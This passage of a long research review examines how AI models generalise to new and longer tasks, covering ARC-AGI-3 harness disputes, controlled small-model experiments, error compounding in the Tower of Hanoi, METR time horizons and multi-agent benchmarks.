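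OpenAI thinks a test should use the settings customers use, because a score from a harness that discards a model's reasoning partly reflects the harness. It reported the 99.9% score in its launch announcement for Astra and treats the benchmark as saturated. ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares all companies' models under the same minimal conditions, in which ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should succeed. The adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It calls Astra "meaningful progress towards generalization" but does not claim that the model is AGI.

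Comparisons between models should stay within one column. TNW admits that its launch coverage set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

Some independent researchers go further and warn that Astra's records rely on "heavy prompt optimization", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That describes the adapter poorly, because it keeps and summarises the model's own work and, according to ARC Prize, contains no advice about the games. The criticism fits harnesses designed around particular games much better. Before the launch, a team at Duke University built one around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but stayed at 0% on the game BP35. ARC Prize concluded that specially engineered harnesses help on the games their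 designers have seen but not on others. The adapter, by contrast, raised scores across 55 games that nobody outside ARC Prize was supposed to have seen.

The model must therefore have worked out the rules itself, since nothing else in the system could have supplied them. Finishing a long game depends on both the model and its memory. People would also do badly at long tasks if they had to forget their thoughts every few seconds, but that would not show that they cannot reason. The Standard score is still informative, because it measures how well a model does when it must rely on notes for everything it has learned. An agent that takes over a job from another agent is similarly limited to what the first one wrote down, so the 62.7% may be the more relevant number for groups of agents.

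Astra was unusually good at such notes. It invented a compact shorthand for each game. For example, it wrote two steps of a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each step stands for the colour of the part to move.

Results from software companies suggest that earlier models also had more ability than their official scores showed. Strands Agents claims that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. Agno lists 96% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games, in a run labelled "cold", meaning without notes from earlier attempts. These are the vendors' own figures, and Agno cautions that the private games are harder. If the figures are even roughly right, part of the official rise reflects models getting better at working with a poor memory.

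### New ability, or practice at this kind of puzzle

The scores may have risen because models now generalise to new tasks, or because developers have trained them on tasks of this type. For the grid puzzles, the second explanation must be at least partly true, given what Gemini knew about the colours. The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. Three of its games were public from July 2025, and its format is easy enough to imitate that a company could generate thousands of similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* identifies this danger and promises to discount such gains "to the extent possible", but keeping the test games secret does not stop developers from training models on similar ones.

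The history of the series also fits this explanation. The o3 model did very well on ARC-AGI-1 but then solved about 3% of ARC-AGI-2. By early 2026 the leading models were doing well on ARC-AGI-2 but scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. A general ability to learn new puzzles should have carried over better. However, the designers make each new version hard for the models available at the time, and part of the drop on ARC-AGI-3 came from the harness.

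Several facts favour generalisation. Each hidden game has its own rules and goal, so practice could teach a model how to investigate a game but not what it would find. Astra also used few actions, which rules out blind search. There is some evidence from outside ARC-AGI too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ends, although the game is a sequel and shares a good deal with its predecessor.

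The two explanations are compatible. If Astra practised on a thousand invented games and then solved a game with unfamiliar rules, it generalised within a genre. Togelius and his colleagues predicted that LLMs would fail at unseen games. For small turn-based puzzle games, that prediction is now wrong, however Astra was trained. But Chollet's definition depends on how much experience a system needed to become skilled, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only the actions inside each game. It leaves out a person's lifetime of ordinary experience and Astra's earlier practice, the amount of which is unknown. Astra's score therefore shows that it learns new games of this kind quickly, but not how efficiently it acquired that skill. A test in a completely different format, taken before anybody could train for it, would be more informative.

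### One player, short games

ARC-AGI-3 tests more aspects of planning than the stacking puzzles do, because the player isn't given a list of actions and their effects. The player must explore, learn how the game works, choose a goal, and find a sequence of moves that reaches it, changing the plan when a move has an unexpected result. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance. ARC Prize disagrees, because Opus 4.6 could play some games almost perfectly through the same text interface once it had the Duke harness.

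The games are also short, with a median human attempt of 7.4 minutes. Unlike in most week-long projects, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end.

Above all, the player works alone, so it never has to divide work, wait for someone else's result or find out what another agent knows. The closest example of coordination is a harness that the company Symbolica built before the launch. An orchestrator that never interacts with the game directly sends other agents to play and receives short written summaries from them. This group solved all three games that were public at the time, but so did Duke's harness, in which a single model searched its own history with short Python programs.

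## Models whose training data is fully known: what transfers and what breaks with length

Outsiders cannot see the training data of Astra or other frontier models. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) say this secrecy limits how precisely anyone can measure the distance between test questions and training data.

Researchers can know exactly what is new to a model if they train a small one on artificial tasks. A program generates every example, so they can leave out a particular combination or length and be certain that the model was never trained on it. However, these tasks are much simpler than real work.

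### Shortest paths on other maps

Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, used grid maps with some of the streets between neighbouring junctions closed. A question gives a start and a destination, and the model replies with compass moves, such as E S E E N. The reply counts as correct only if the route is open and no shorter one exists.

The researchers trained an eight-layer model from scratch in two stages. It first learned to continue long random walks, using ten million examples across all the maps. After this stage it could reach any destination, but never by a shortest path. It then learned from examples of shortest paths of at most 20 moves, all on a single map of 2,000 junctions.

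The model succeeded more than 90% of the time on paths of up to 20 moves on three other maps, which shared no junctions with the training map. Success fell to 77% for paths of 21 to 30 moves and 53% for paths of 31 to 40, and the decline was nearly the same on the training map as on the others.

*Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving*, an abstract about a similar test, compares the transfer between maps to a New Yorker who can find short routes in Paris as soon as they have a map. Tong and colleagues' model had already been trained on random walks through every test map, but not on shortest paths there, so it must have carried over the method of finding them. The researchers could also estimate the remaining distance to the destination from the model's internal activity, even on a map outside the shortest-path training. This suggests a method such as moving to a neighbouring junction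 that is closer to the goal, which works on any map.

### Recursive instability

The model might fail on long paths simply because they contain more places to go wrong. To test this, Tong and colleagues cut each long path into two parts of at most 20 moves and had the model solve the parts separately.

| | 21–30 moves | 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both parts correct when solved separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
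| Whole path correct, among paths whose parts were both correct | 81.1% | 58.9% |

As the paths got longer, the model's success on the separate parts fell only a little, but its success at producing a whole path whose parts it could solve fell much more. Tong and colleagues call this recursive instability, meaning that the model has learned a rule but cannot reliably apply it more times in a row than it did in training.

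The term describes the failure but doesn't fully explain it. Cutting the path in half also helps the model because the researchers take the halfway junction from a correct solution. On the whole path, the model must head for a destination farther away than any in its training. It must also work out its position from the moves so far, since its reply lists only compass directions, not junctions. Splitting the path between two agents would require first finding a good halfway point, which is part of the problem.

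Adding examples with 32 or 34 moves, as about 1% of the training data, raised success on 30-move paths to nearly 90%. Examples with 22 or 24 moves did little even when they made up 12% of the data, and examples with 80 moves made the results worse. But a model trained on 32-move paths is no longer generalising to longer paths when it solves one of 30 moves, so the added examples only raise the length limit.

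The breadth of the training questions mattered most for transfer to other maps. Pairing each start with many more destinations raised success from 8% to only 29% when the questions involved 4% of the training map's junctions, but from 47% to 91% when they involved 32%. The model also learned more from many questions with one solution each than from fewer questions with 32 solutions each.

Reinforcement learning, with a reward for every correct shortest path, never beat the best model trained on worked examples. It did keep the model stable over many rounds of training, whereas repeated training on worked examples eventually made the model worse. Tong and colleagues point out that finding a shortest path is almost as easy as checking one, and that reinforcement learning has more to offer where checking is much easier than finding. Using more computation to answer helped at every path length,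 but success still fell steeply as the paths grew, even when the researchers drew ten answers and kept the shortest.

### A held-out combination

Tong and colleagues' model answered directly, whereas Zhao and colleagues studied models that write out intermediate steps before the answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). Their tasks apply simple operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end.

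In one experiment, the model practised three of the four possible two-step combinations, and the researchers held out the fourth. Applied to the string APPL, the combinations work like this:

| Instructions | Written step | Answer | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, then F2 | NCCY | CCYN | Yes |
| F2, then F1 | PPLA | CCYN | Yes |
| F2, then F2 | PPLA | PLAP | Yes |
| F1, then F1 | NCCY | APPL | No |

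The training data included F1 in both positions, so only the combination in the last row was new. The model wrote the intermediate step correctly every time, but its final answer was right in only 0.01% of cases. According to Zhao and colleagues, it copied the most similar pattern from training, here continuing as if the second instruction were F2. They conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

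The choice of training combinations weakens this conclusion. In the three training rows, F2 always follows F1. A model that ignored the second instruction whenever the first was F1 would make no mistakes in training but would fail on the combination the researchers held out. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn a shortcut when nothing in its training penalises it. It is weaker evidence about models trained on hundreds of combinations. The model generally learned an unseen kind of example after further training in which about 0.015% of the examples were of that kind.

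Models failed just as abruptly when the length of the problem changed. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on two-step problems only. Both then solved every two-step problem but no one-step problems. Llama solved no three-step problems, and Qwen solved 0.26% of them. Accumulated errors cannot explain failure on a single step, so the models had evidently learned to always use two steps. Similarly, models trained only on four-letter strings got every three-letter and five-letter string wrong, often by adding or dropping letters to reach four.

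Small changes in format also lowered success rates. At a 5% noise level, Llama's success rate fell from 100% to 32% and Qwen's fell to 10%. But some of this noise deleted letters, which changes the string's length as well as its format.

### Short chains that extend to longer ones

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) obtained much better results on a similar task in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They used Qwen3-4B, an existing model whose earlier training data is not public, so only the final stage of training is fully known. The model had to apply a list of operations to a sequence of symbols: reversing it, rotating it, substituting symbols, duplicating or removing duplicates. At each step it wrote down the current sequence and the operations still to do.

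The table gives success rates by chain length. The mixed training set contained three-step chains and some five-step chains that used at most two different operations.

| Training chains | Steps written out? | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | Yes | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3 steps | Yes | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3 and 5 steps | Yes | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
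| 3 steps | No | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
| 3 and 5 steps | No | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

A model trained only on three-step chains solved 79% of nine-step chains when it wrote out its steps. It solved 99.3% of three-step chains, so it would have solved about 98% of nine-step chains if its error rate per step had stayed the same. That rate rose with length, perhaps partly because duplication can make the later sequences longer and harder to copy.

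The model could also recombine operations. In another experiment, the researchers excluded one operation from every multi-step training chain and trained the model on it only in isolation. On nine-step tests, the model succeeded 87% of the time when the excluded operation was reversal and 67% when it was duplication. Without written steps, the success rates were 5.5% and 3.4%.

Success also depends on what the model writes down. When Liang and colleagues removed the running record of the current input and the remaining operations, average success on seven-step chains fell from 85% to 68%. The record probably helps because, after six of nine steps, it looks like the start of a three-step problem, which is familiar to the model. A string of compass moves never shortens the problem in this way, because the model must reconstruct its position from the whole string.

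Liang and colleagues support these results with a proof. A chain can go wrong only if some step contains the first mistake, and up to that point the model is working from correct intermediate results. The expected error on the chain, R, is therefore limited by the expected errors r₁ to r_T on its T separate steps:

R ≤ C × (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

The factor C depends on how much text the model writes per step but not on the number of steps. The bound explains how a model can solve a combination it has never seen if each step resembles steps from its training. It doesn't guarantee success on very long chains, because the sum can grow with every step.

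### Why the results differ

Model size cannot explain why the two studies of written steps disagree. Liang and colleagues succeeded with Qwen3-4B, while the larger Qwen3-14B failed in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Written steps cannot fully explain it either, because both groups' models used them, and those in Zhao and colleagues' tests also recorded the current string and the remaining operation.

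Training on a mixture of chain lengths helps but is not essential. Liang and colleagues' model reached 79% on nine-step chains after training only on three-step chains, and 90% after training on a mixture.

The most likely explanation is the structure of the tasks. With five operations there are 125 possible three-step chains, so a rule that ignores one of the instructions will usually give wrong answers in training, but with two operations and three practised combinations, such a rule can be perfectly accurate. Tong and colleagues' finding that broad coverage drives transfer fits this explanation. The names may matter too. Liang and colleagues' examples use labels such as "Rev" and "Dup", which a pretrained model could connect with operations learned in pretraining, while "F1" gives no clue to the operation. No single experiment has yet varied both the number of combinations and the labels,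 which is necessary to separate these causes.

Zhao and colleagues propose a more general explanation, that success depends on the distance between the training and test distributions. They prove that

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

where B is the largest possible error and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two distributions differ. This is only an upper limit, so a large Δ permits failure but does not predict it. If the training and test questions have nothing in common, Δ is 1 and the formula allows any test error at all. Both of Tong and colleagues' tests are of this kind, yet their model succeeded on more than 90% of the paths on other maps and only 53% of the longest paths. A useful theory of generalisation has to specify which differences matter.

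### Operations that interfere with each other

In *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?* (Qi, Ye and Bian, 2026), the models had to find which operations to apply, whereas the models in the Zhao and Liang studies were told. The model sees two 6-by-6 boards of digits and must produce a series of moves that turns one into the other. A move can shift a row or column, swap it with its neighbour, or rotate a block of four cells.

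Researchers trained seven models on 30 million examples with one to nine moves. The largest model solved 79.6% of new examples made in the same way but with up to 12 moves. The researchers then built examples from combinations of moves that partly cancel or hide each other's effects. The largest model solved 55.3% of these, and 15.8% of those with nine to 12 moves. The gap between the two kinds of examples also appeared at lengths included in the training data.

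Success returned to roughly the ordinary level when Qi and colleagues either limited the interference between moves or supplied every move except the last. Knowing each operation is therefore not enough when the effects overlap, as they do when two programmers change the same function. These models produced their moves without writing down the intermediate boards, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that writing them down might have helped.

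### Whether small models can stand in for large ones

The models in all these experiments are vastly smaller than commercial models and were trained on far less varied material. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the small size of their models may raise doubts about practical relevance. They did test their advice about training data on a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, using mathematical word problems. Training on a wide range of problem types raised its accuracy in one category from 70% to 82%, while training on ten solutions to each of fewer problems raised it only to 72%. This supports the finding about breadth, but they did not repeat the length test on the larger model.

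Zhao and colleagues tested the widest range of model sizes, from 62,000 weights to 14 billion, and found the same kinds of failure throughout. I would not take this as proof that size is irrelevant, because they trained the larger models on a single narrow template. A model that can do two steps but not one has learned a habit it would never have picked up from its ordinary users.

In Qi and colleagues' results, the gap between ordinary examples and examples with interfering moves shrank from 39 percentage points in the model with 11 million weights to 24 in the model with 88 million. The gap had widened as size increased among the smallest models, and the later narrowing may not continue, but these results don't support the idea that scale never helps with recombination.

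*Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-4, a much larger model, also did worse on shortest-path problems as the paths grew longer. Newer models can carry out far longer sequences, as Gemini 3.1 Pro does in Blocksworld, but nobody outside Google can say whether Gemini learned a method on short plans and extended it, or practised on long ones.

The small models' successes are therefore better evidence about language models in general than their failures are. A failure may disappear with more weights, broader training data or written intermediate steps. But one clear success refutes the claim that language models can only repeat what they have seen, and the transfer between maps and the recombined chains both do this.

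## Many steps in a row: from the Tower of Hanoi to day-long tasks

The small models in the last section often failed when a task needed more steps than the tasks they were trained on. According to a well-known argument, every language model must fail as tasks get longer, whatever its size or training, because small errors accumulate.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then

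success over n steps = pⁿ

The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and a model needs about 99.93% accuracy per move for an even chance of getting them all right.

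| Accuracy per move | Chance of solving ten disks | Moves until the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.003% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 36% | 693 |
| 99.93% | 49% | 990 |
| 99.99% | 90% | 6,931 |

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument famous in 2023 with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each depending on those before it. LeCun's version of the argument counts tokens instead of steps. If each token has a probability e of making the answer wrong, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. In posts copied to the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

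Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that if e is 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words. Chatbots regularly write correct answers many times longer than that, so either e is much smaller or the assumptions are wrong.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes tasks ten times as long feasible, though the gain looks negligible on a test of single steps. The length of task a model can finish could therefore keep growing quickly while progress on short tests appears to stall.

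### Errors that models correct, and errors that spread

Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model might drift back towards the truth after a mistake. LeCun also said that LLMs "certainly can't plan" and produce one word after another without thinking about the answer (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). The interview predates models that reason at length before answering.

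Miranda proposes an alternative formula that allows for recovery. At each step, a model that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r. Over a long task, the chance of being on track at any given step settles at r/(r + e) instead of falling to zero. If e is 1% and r is 10%, it settles at about 91%, whether the task has a thousand steps or a million. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to be tested with a proof checker as the verifier, and has no results yet.

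The ability to recover from mistakes helps more in some tasks than in others, because an agent can rewrite a faulty function but cannot unsend an email. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player can reverse a legal but useless move. But when a model submits a list of moves, one illegal move invalidates the list unless the model notices and corrects it before answering.

The formula can also be too optimistic. If accuracy per step declines during a task, even before the first mistake, success falls faster than the formula would predict from the accuracy of the early steps. And where recovery is possible, a mistake that makes further mistakes more likely also makes it harder for the model to recover.

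### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave four puzzles, at increasing sizes, to models that reason before they answer. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, block stacking, a game of swapping checkers, and a river crossing with a small boat. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They had no tools and had to write out every move, which a simulator then checked.

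Each model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method did not help in the Tower of Hanoi or the checkers game. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise.

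A constant error rate does not fit these results well. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle 97% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle 77% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks but failed with eight, typically making its first mistake around move 40 of 255. It got through more than 100 moves with ten disks, but fewer than 50 with 12. Its accuracy per move evidently depended on the size of the puzzle as well as on the number of moves already made.

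Lawsen (2025) raised three main objections in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. First, long solutions approach the models' output limit. At ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. Second, the river crossing has no solution for six or more pairs of passengers with a boat that holds three, so the models had failed at an impossible task. Third, when asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves, models nearly always wrote a correct one. Lawsen acknowledges running too few trials for a firm statistical result.

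Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper to drop Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. The remaining results still show the collapse. An output limit cannot explain a mistake at move 40 when the model has room for thousands of moves, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. Randomness in choosing tokens was not the main cause either. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, it failed at eight disks, whereas with the usual random choice it still solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles.

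The third objection weakens Apple's conclusion more. A model that can write a program to solve the puzzle can produce the method, so when it fails to write out the moves, it is failing to carry the method out. But writing the program doesn't prove that the model generalises, because programs for this puzzle are common on the web. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools for this reason, arguing that a program would show little about whether the model understood the puzzle.

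The river crossing provides better evidence about novelty. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi but failed at an 11-move river crossing with three pairs of passengers. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are rare on the web and that the model had seen few of them. If so, familiarity mattered more than length. However, they could not check the training data, and the river crossing also offers more choices at each step.

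The limit is much higher for later models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also without tools, writes valid Blocksworld plans with hundreds of steps. Apple measured a real collapse, but not a fixed limit on what language models can do.

### Carrying out a plan that somebody else made

Sinha and colleagues think Apple's puzzles mix up planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, with execution, which is carrying them out. They built a task that requires only execution, because the model is given the knowledge it needs in a dictionary and the plan as a list of words. The dictionary assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many common words. At every turn, the researchers name one or more words, and the model must look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total after both words is 7.

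In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families received one word at a time and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first word, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still having made no mistakes after 15 words. Larger models went much longer without a mistake than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

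Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversation went on. The growing length of the text or the models' own earlier mistakes could have caused this decline. To separate these causes, the researchers altered the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then tested the model on turn 100. Accuracy on that turn fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion weights were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suspect it comes from training models to continue a text in the most likely way, since a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

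When the Qwen3 models could reason before each answer, the effect disappeared, even if every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, showing only the most recent turns also reduced the effect, but this works only if the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking models to check their own work helped less, because they made mistakes when checking too.

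Finally, the researchers measured how many words a model can add up in a single answer and still be right at least 80% of the time. The last column gives the per-step accuracy that would produce this result if errors were independent.

| Model | Steps in one answer | Implied accuracy per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude-4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

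GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although their accuracy differed by less than 0.2 percentage points. Models that answered without written reasoning could not get past six steps. All these models date from 2025. Addition is an unusually forgiving task, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, so the ranking might be different on a task where each step depends on the one before.

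Real agents also seem to repeat their mistakes. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published records of agents that had failed at web shopping, simulated household tasks and general research questions. They judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. The estimate is rough because it relies on their reading of other people's notes.

### A million moves without a mistake

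If long histories and old mistakes cause errors, one remedy is to give each step to an agent that sees neither. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) for the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason before answering. Each agent saw the current position, the previous move and a description of the strategy, then returned a single move and the new position for the next agent.

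Several agents answered independently at every step, and the system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other, such as 3–0 or 4–1. It also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers were a sign of confusion. The error rate was around 10% for answers past about 700 tokens, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

Meyerson and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of getting all s steps right. If agents are right with probability p, their errors are independent, all wrong votes go to the same alternative, and an answer needs a lead of k votes, then

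chance of success = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With a lead of one vote, this reduces to pˢ, the original compounding formula, and at 99.9% accuracy per move the chance of a perfect million-move solution is practically zero. Requiring a lead of two raises that chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need few extra votes per step.

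The full run had no mistakes, but one move took 18 rounds of voting, which would be extremely unlikely if errors were fully independent. Voting fails if most agents give the same wrong answer, and copies of one model are especially likely to make the same mistake.

Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, had found that majority voting helped only slightly. They tested it with Gemma3 12B, generating every answer from the same conversation history, so any mistake in that history was present for every vote. The one-move agents had a fresh context and a position that earlier votes had already checked, which may explain much of the difference.

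The agents did no planning; the researchers defined what counted as a step and wrote the strategy into every prompt. They present the experiment as a test of execution. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide, since an agent can choose the next move from the position of the disks alone. The state of a software project is much harder to summarise. Two good programmers may also write different code, so a system cannot simply count identical answers.

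Meyerson and colleagues describe their result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that no monolithic single agent could find. This is true of a model that has to write a million moves in one answer. But a single program that calls the same model repeatedly, with a fresh context each time, would be the same system, and one agent with a code interpreter could print the solution in moments. The experiment shows that unreliable parts can form a reliable whole, but people still had to do the harder job of dividing the task into steps.

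### METR's time horizons

A puzzle's length can be measured in steps, but nobody can say how many steps it takes to fix a program. METR therefore measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It runs a model on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human working time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The model may need far less or far more time than the person does.

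| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours |

The first three values come from January 2026, when METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks. Changing the tasks alone raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, and lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less.

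Such revisions matter more as models improve. When a model solves nearly every task in the set, its curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and a small change in method can move the crossing by hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The figure for Mythos Preview, added in May, is therefore a lower bound. The revisions are too small to account for the rise from one hour to about 12 within a year, but the horizons cannot show whether today's best models could handle a project that takes a person several weeks.

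METR also reports an 80% horizon, and comparing it with the 50% horizon is a way to test the compounding argument. If a model failed at a constant rate for every minute of human work, its success would shrink by the same fraction each minute, and

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes and a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If its failure rate per minute of task length had been constant, 80% success at 27 minutes would have meant 50% success at only 84 minutes. Opus 4.5 was therefore much better at long tasks than you would expect from its results on short ones or, equivalently, surprisingly unreliable on short ones.

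One explanation is that tasks differ in more than length. A model may fail some half-hour tasks every time because it lacks the knowledge, yet easily complete an eight-hour task made up of familiar work. Another is that agents correct many of their mistakes, so a longer task also offers more chances to recover. The ratio is consistent with both explanations, and it depends partly on the shape of curve that METR chose to fit. But it is evidence against treating a long task as a series of short ones, each with the same risk of failure.

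Suppose an orchestrator splits a task of nearly five hours into ten parts of about half an hour, assigns them to different agents, and each part succeeds 80% of the time. If the parts are independent and nobody checks them, all ten succeed only 11% of the time, compared with 50% for a single agent on whole tasks of that length. Real parts are not independent, and a good orchestrator would choose them with care. Still, dividing the work helps only if there is a way to check the parts and repeat those that fail, as voting provided for the Tower of Hanoi.

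### Where agents fail as a task gets longer

METR compares different tasks, so its results cannot show what happens when the same task becomes longer. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, April 2026) introduced a benchmark for this purpose called HORIZON, which covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers lengthened tasks either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks into one. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions needed to solve it, so an agent's wasted actions, such as repeating a useless click, did not count.

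GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet both did worse as tasks got longer. Success usually held steady or declined gently at first, then dropped sharply. A constant error rate per step would instead cause the biggest losses at the start. The number of steps at which agents broke down varied by setting. The drop came very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases, while agents struggled on robot tasks after even a small extension.

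Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into seven types. Four of them, which arise while the agent is working, account for 72.5% of failures:

- not noticing a change in the environment, as when a command fails and the agent carries on as if it had worked
- misreading the instructions
- planning badly, for example by deleting a backup before the data has finished copying
- building on an earlier mistake, such as a faulty table that every later calculation uses

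The other 27.5% come from how the agent stores and uses information. It may run out of memory, make a false assumption, or overlook an instruction still in its context. Many steps after being told never to touch the payment records, an agent may propose deleting part of their index.

A language model sorted most of the failures into types. On 40 failures, it agreed closely with one human expert (0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while two experts agreed less with each other (0.61). The boundaries between the types are therefore uncertain, and one failure can belong to several.

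The researchers argue that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix these problems and that agents need better planning and memory. The advice is sensible, but their success curves cover only two models from 2025, too few to establish what stronger models would do. METR's time horizons for later models suggest that better models and harnesses have fixed much of the problem, at least in software.

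Unnoticed changes in the environment are a greater concern when several agents share a workspace. An agent working alone encounters such changes when a page loads slowly or another program renames a folder. In a group, the other agents change files all the time, so an agent that relies on what it read an hour ago may be working from an outdated version.

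## Groups with divided information or unfamiliar partners: controlled tests

A group of agents may fail because the model could not do the task at all. But a 2025 study of popular multi-agent systems on mathematics and coding tasks, by Pan, Cemri and others, traced many failures to ineffective communication, poor collaboration and conflicting behaviour, according to *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026). For example, an agent might leave out a detail that its partner needs, ignore a partner's correct result, or undo a partner's work. To measure how much such problems reduce a group's performance, researchers have to compare the group with a single agent doing the same task.

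### Each agent holds part of the data

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 30 small computing problems. They split the input evenly among 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 agents, all running the same model. The agents had no assigned roles and had up to 100 rounds to submit their answers. Depending on the experiment, they could use direct messages, broadcasts or shared files.

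The problems have three levels, which differ in how much information the agents must exchange. For example, one agent might hold the numbers 4 and 9, a second 7 and 2, and a third 5 and 8.

| Level | Example | What the agents need from each other |
|---|---|---|
| I | Find the largest number | Each agent sends its own largest number (9, 7 or 8) to one agent, which announces 9. |
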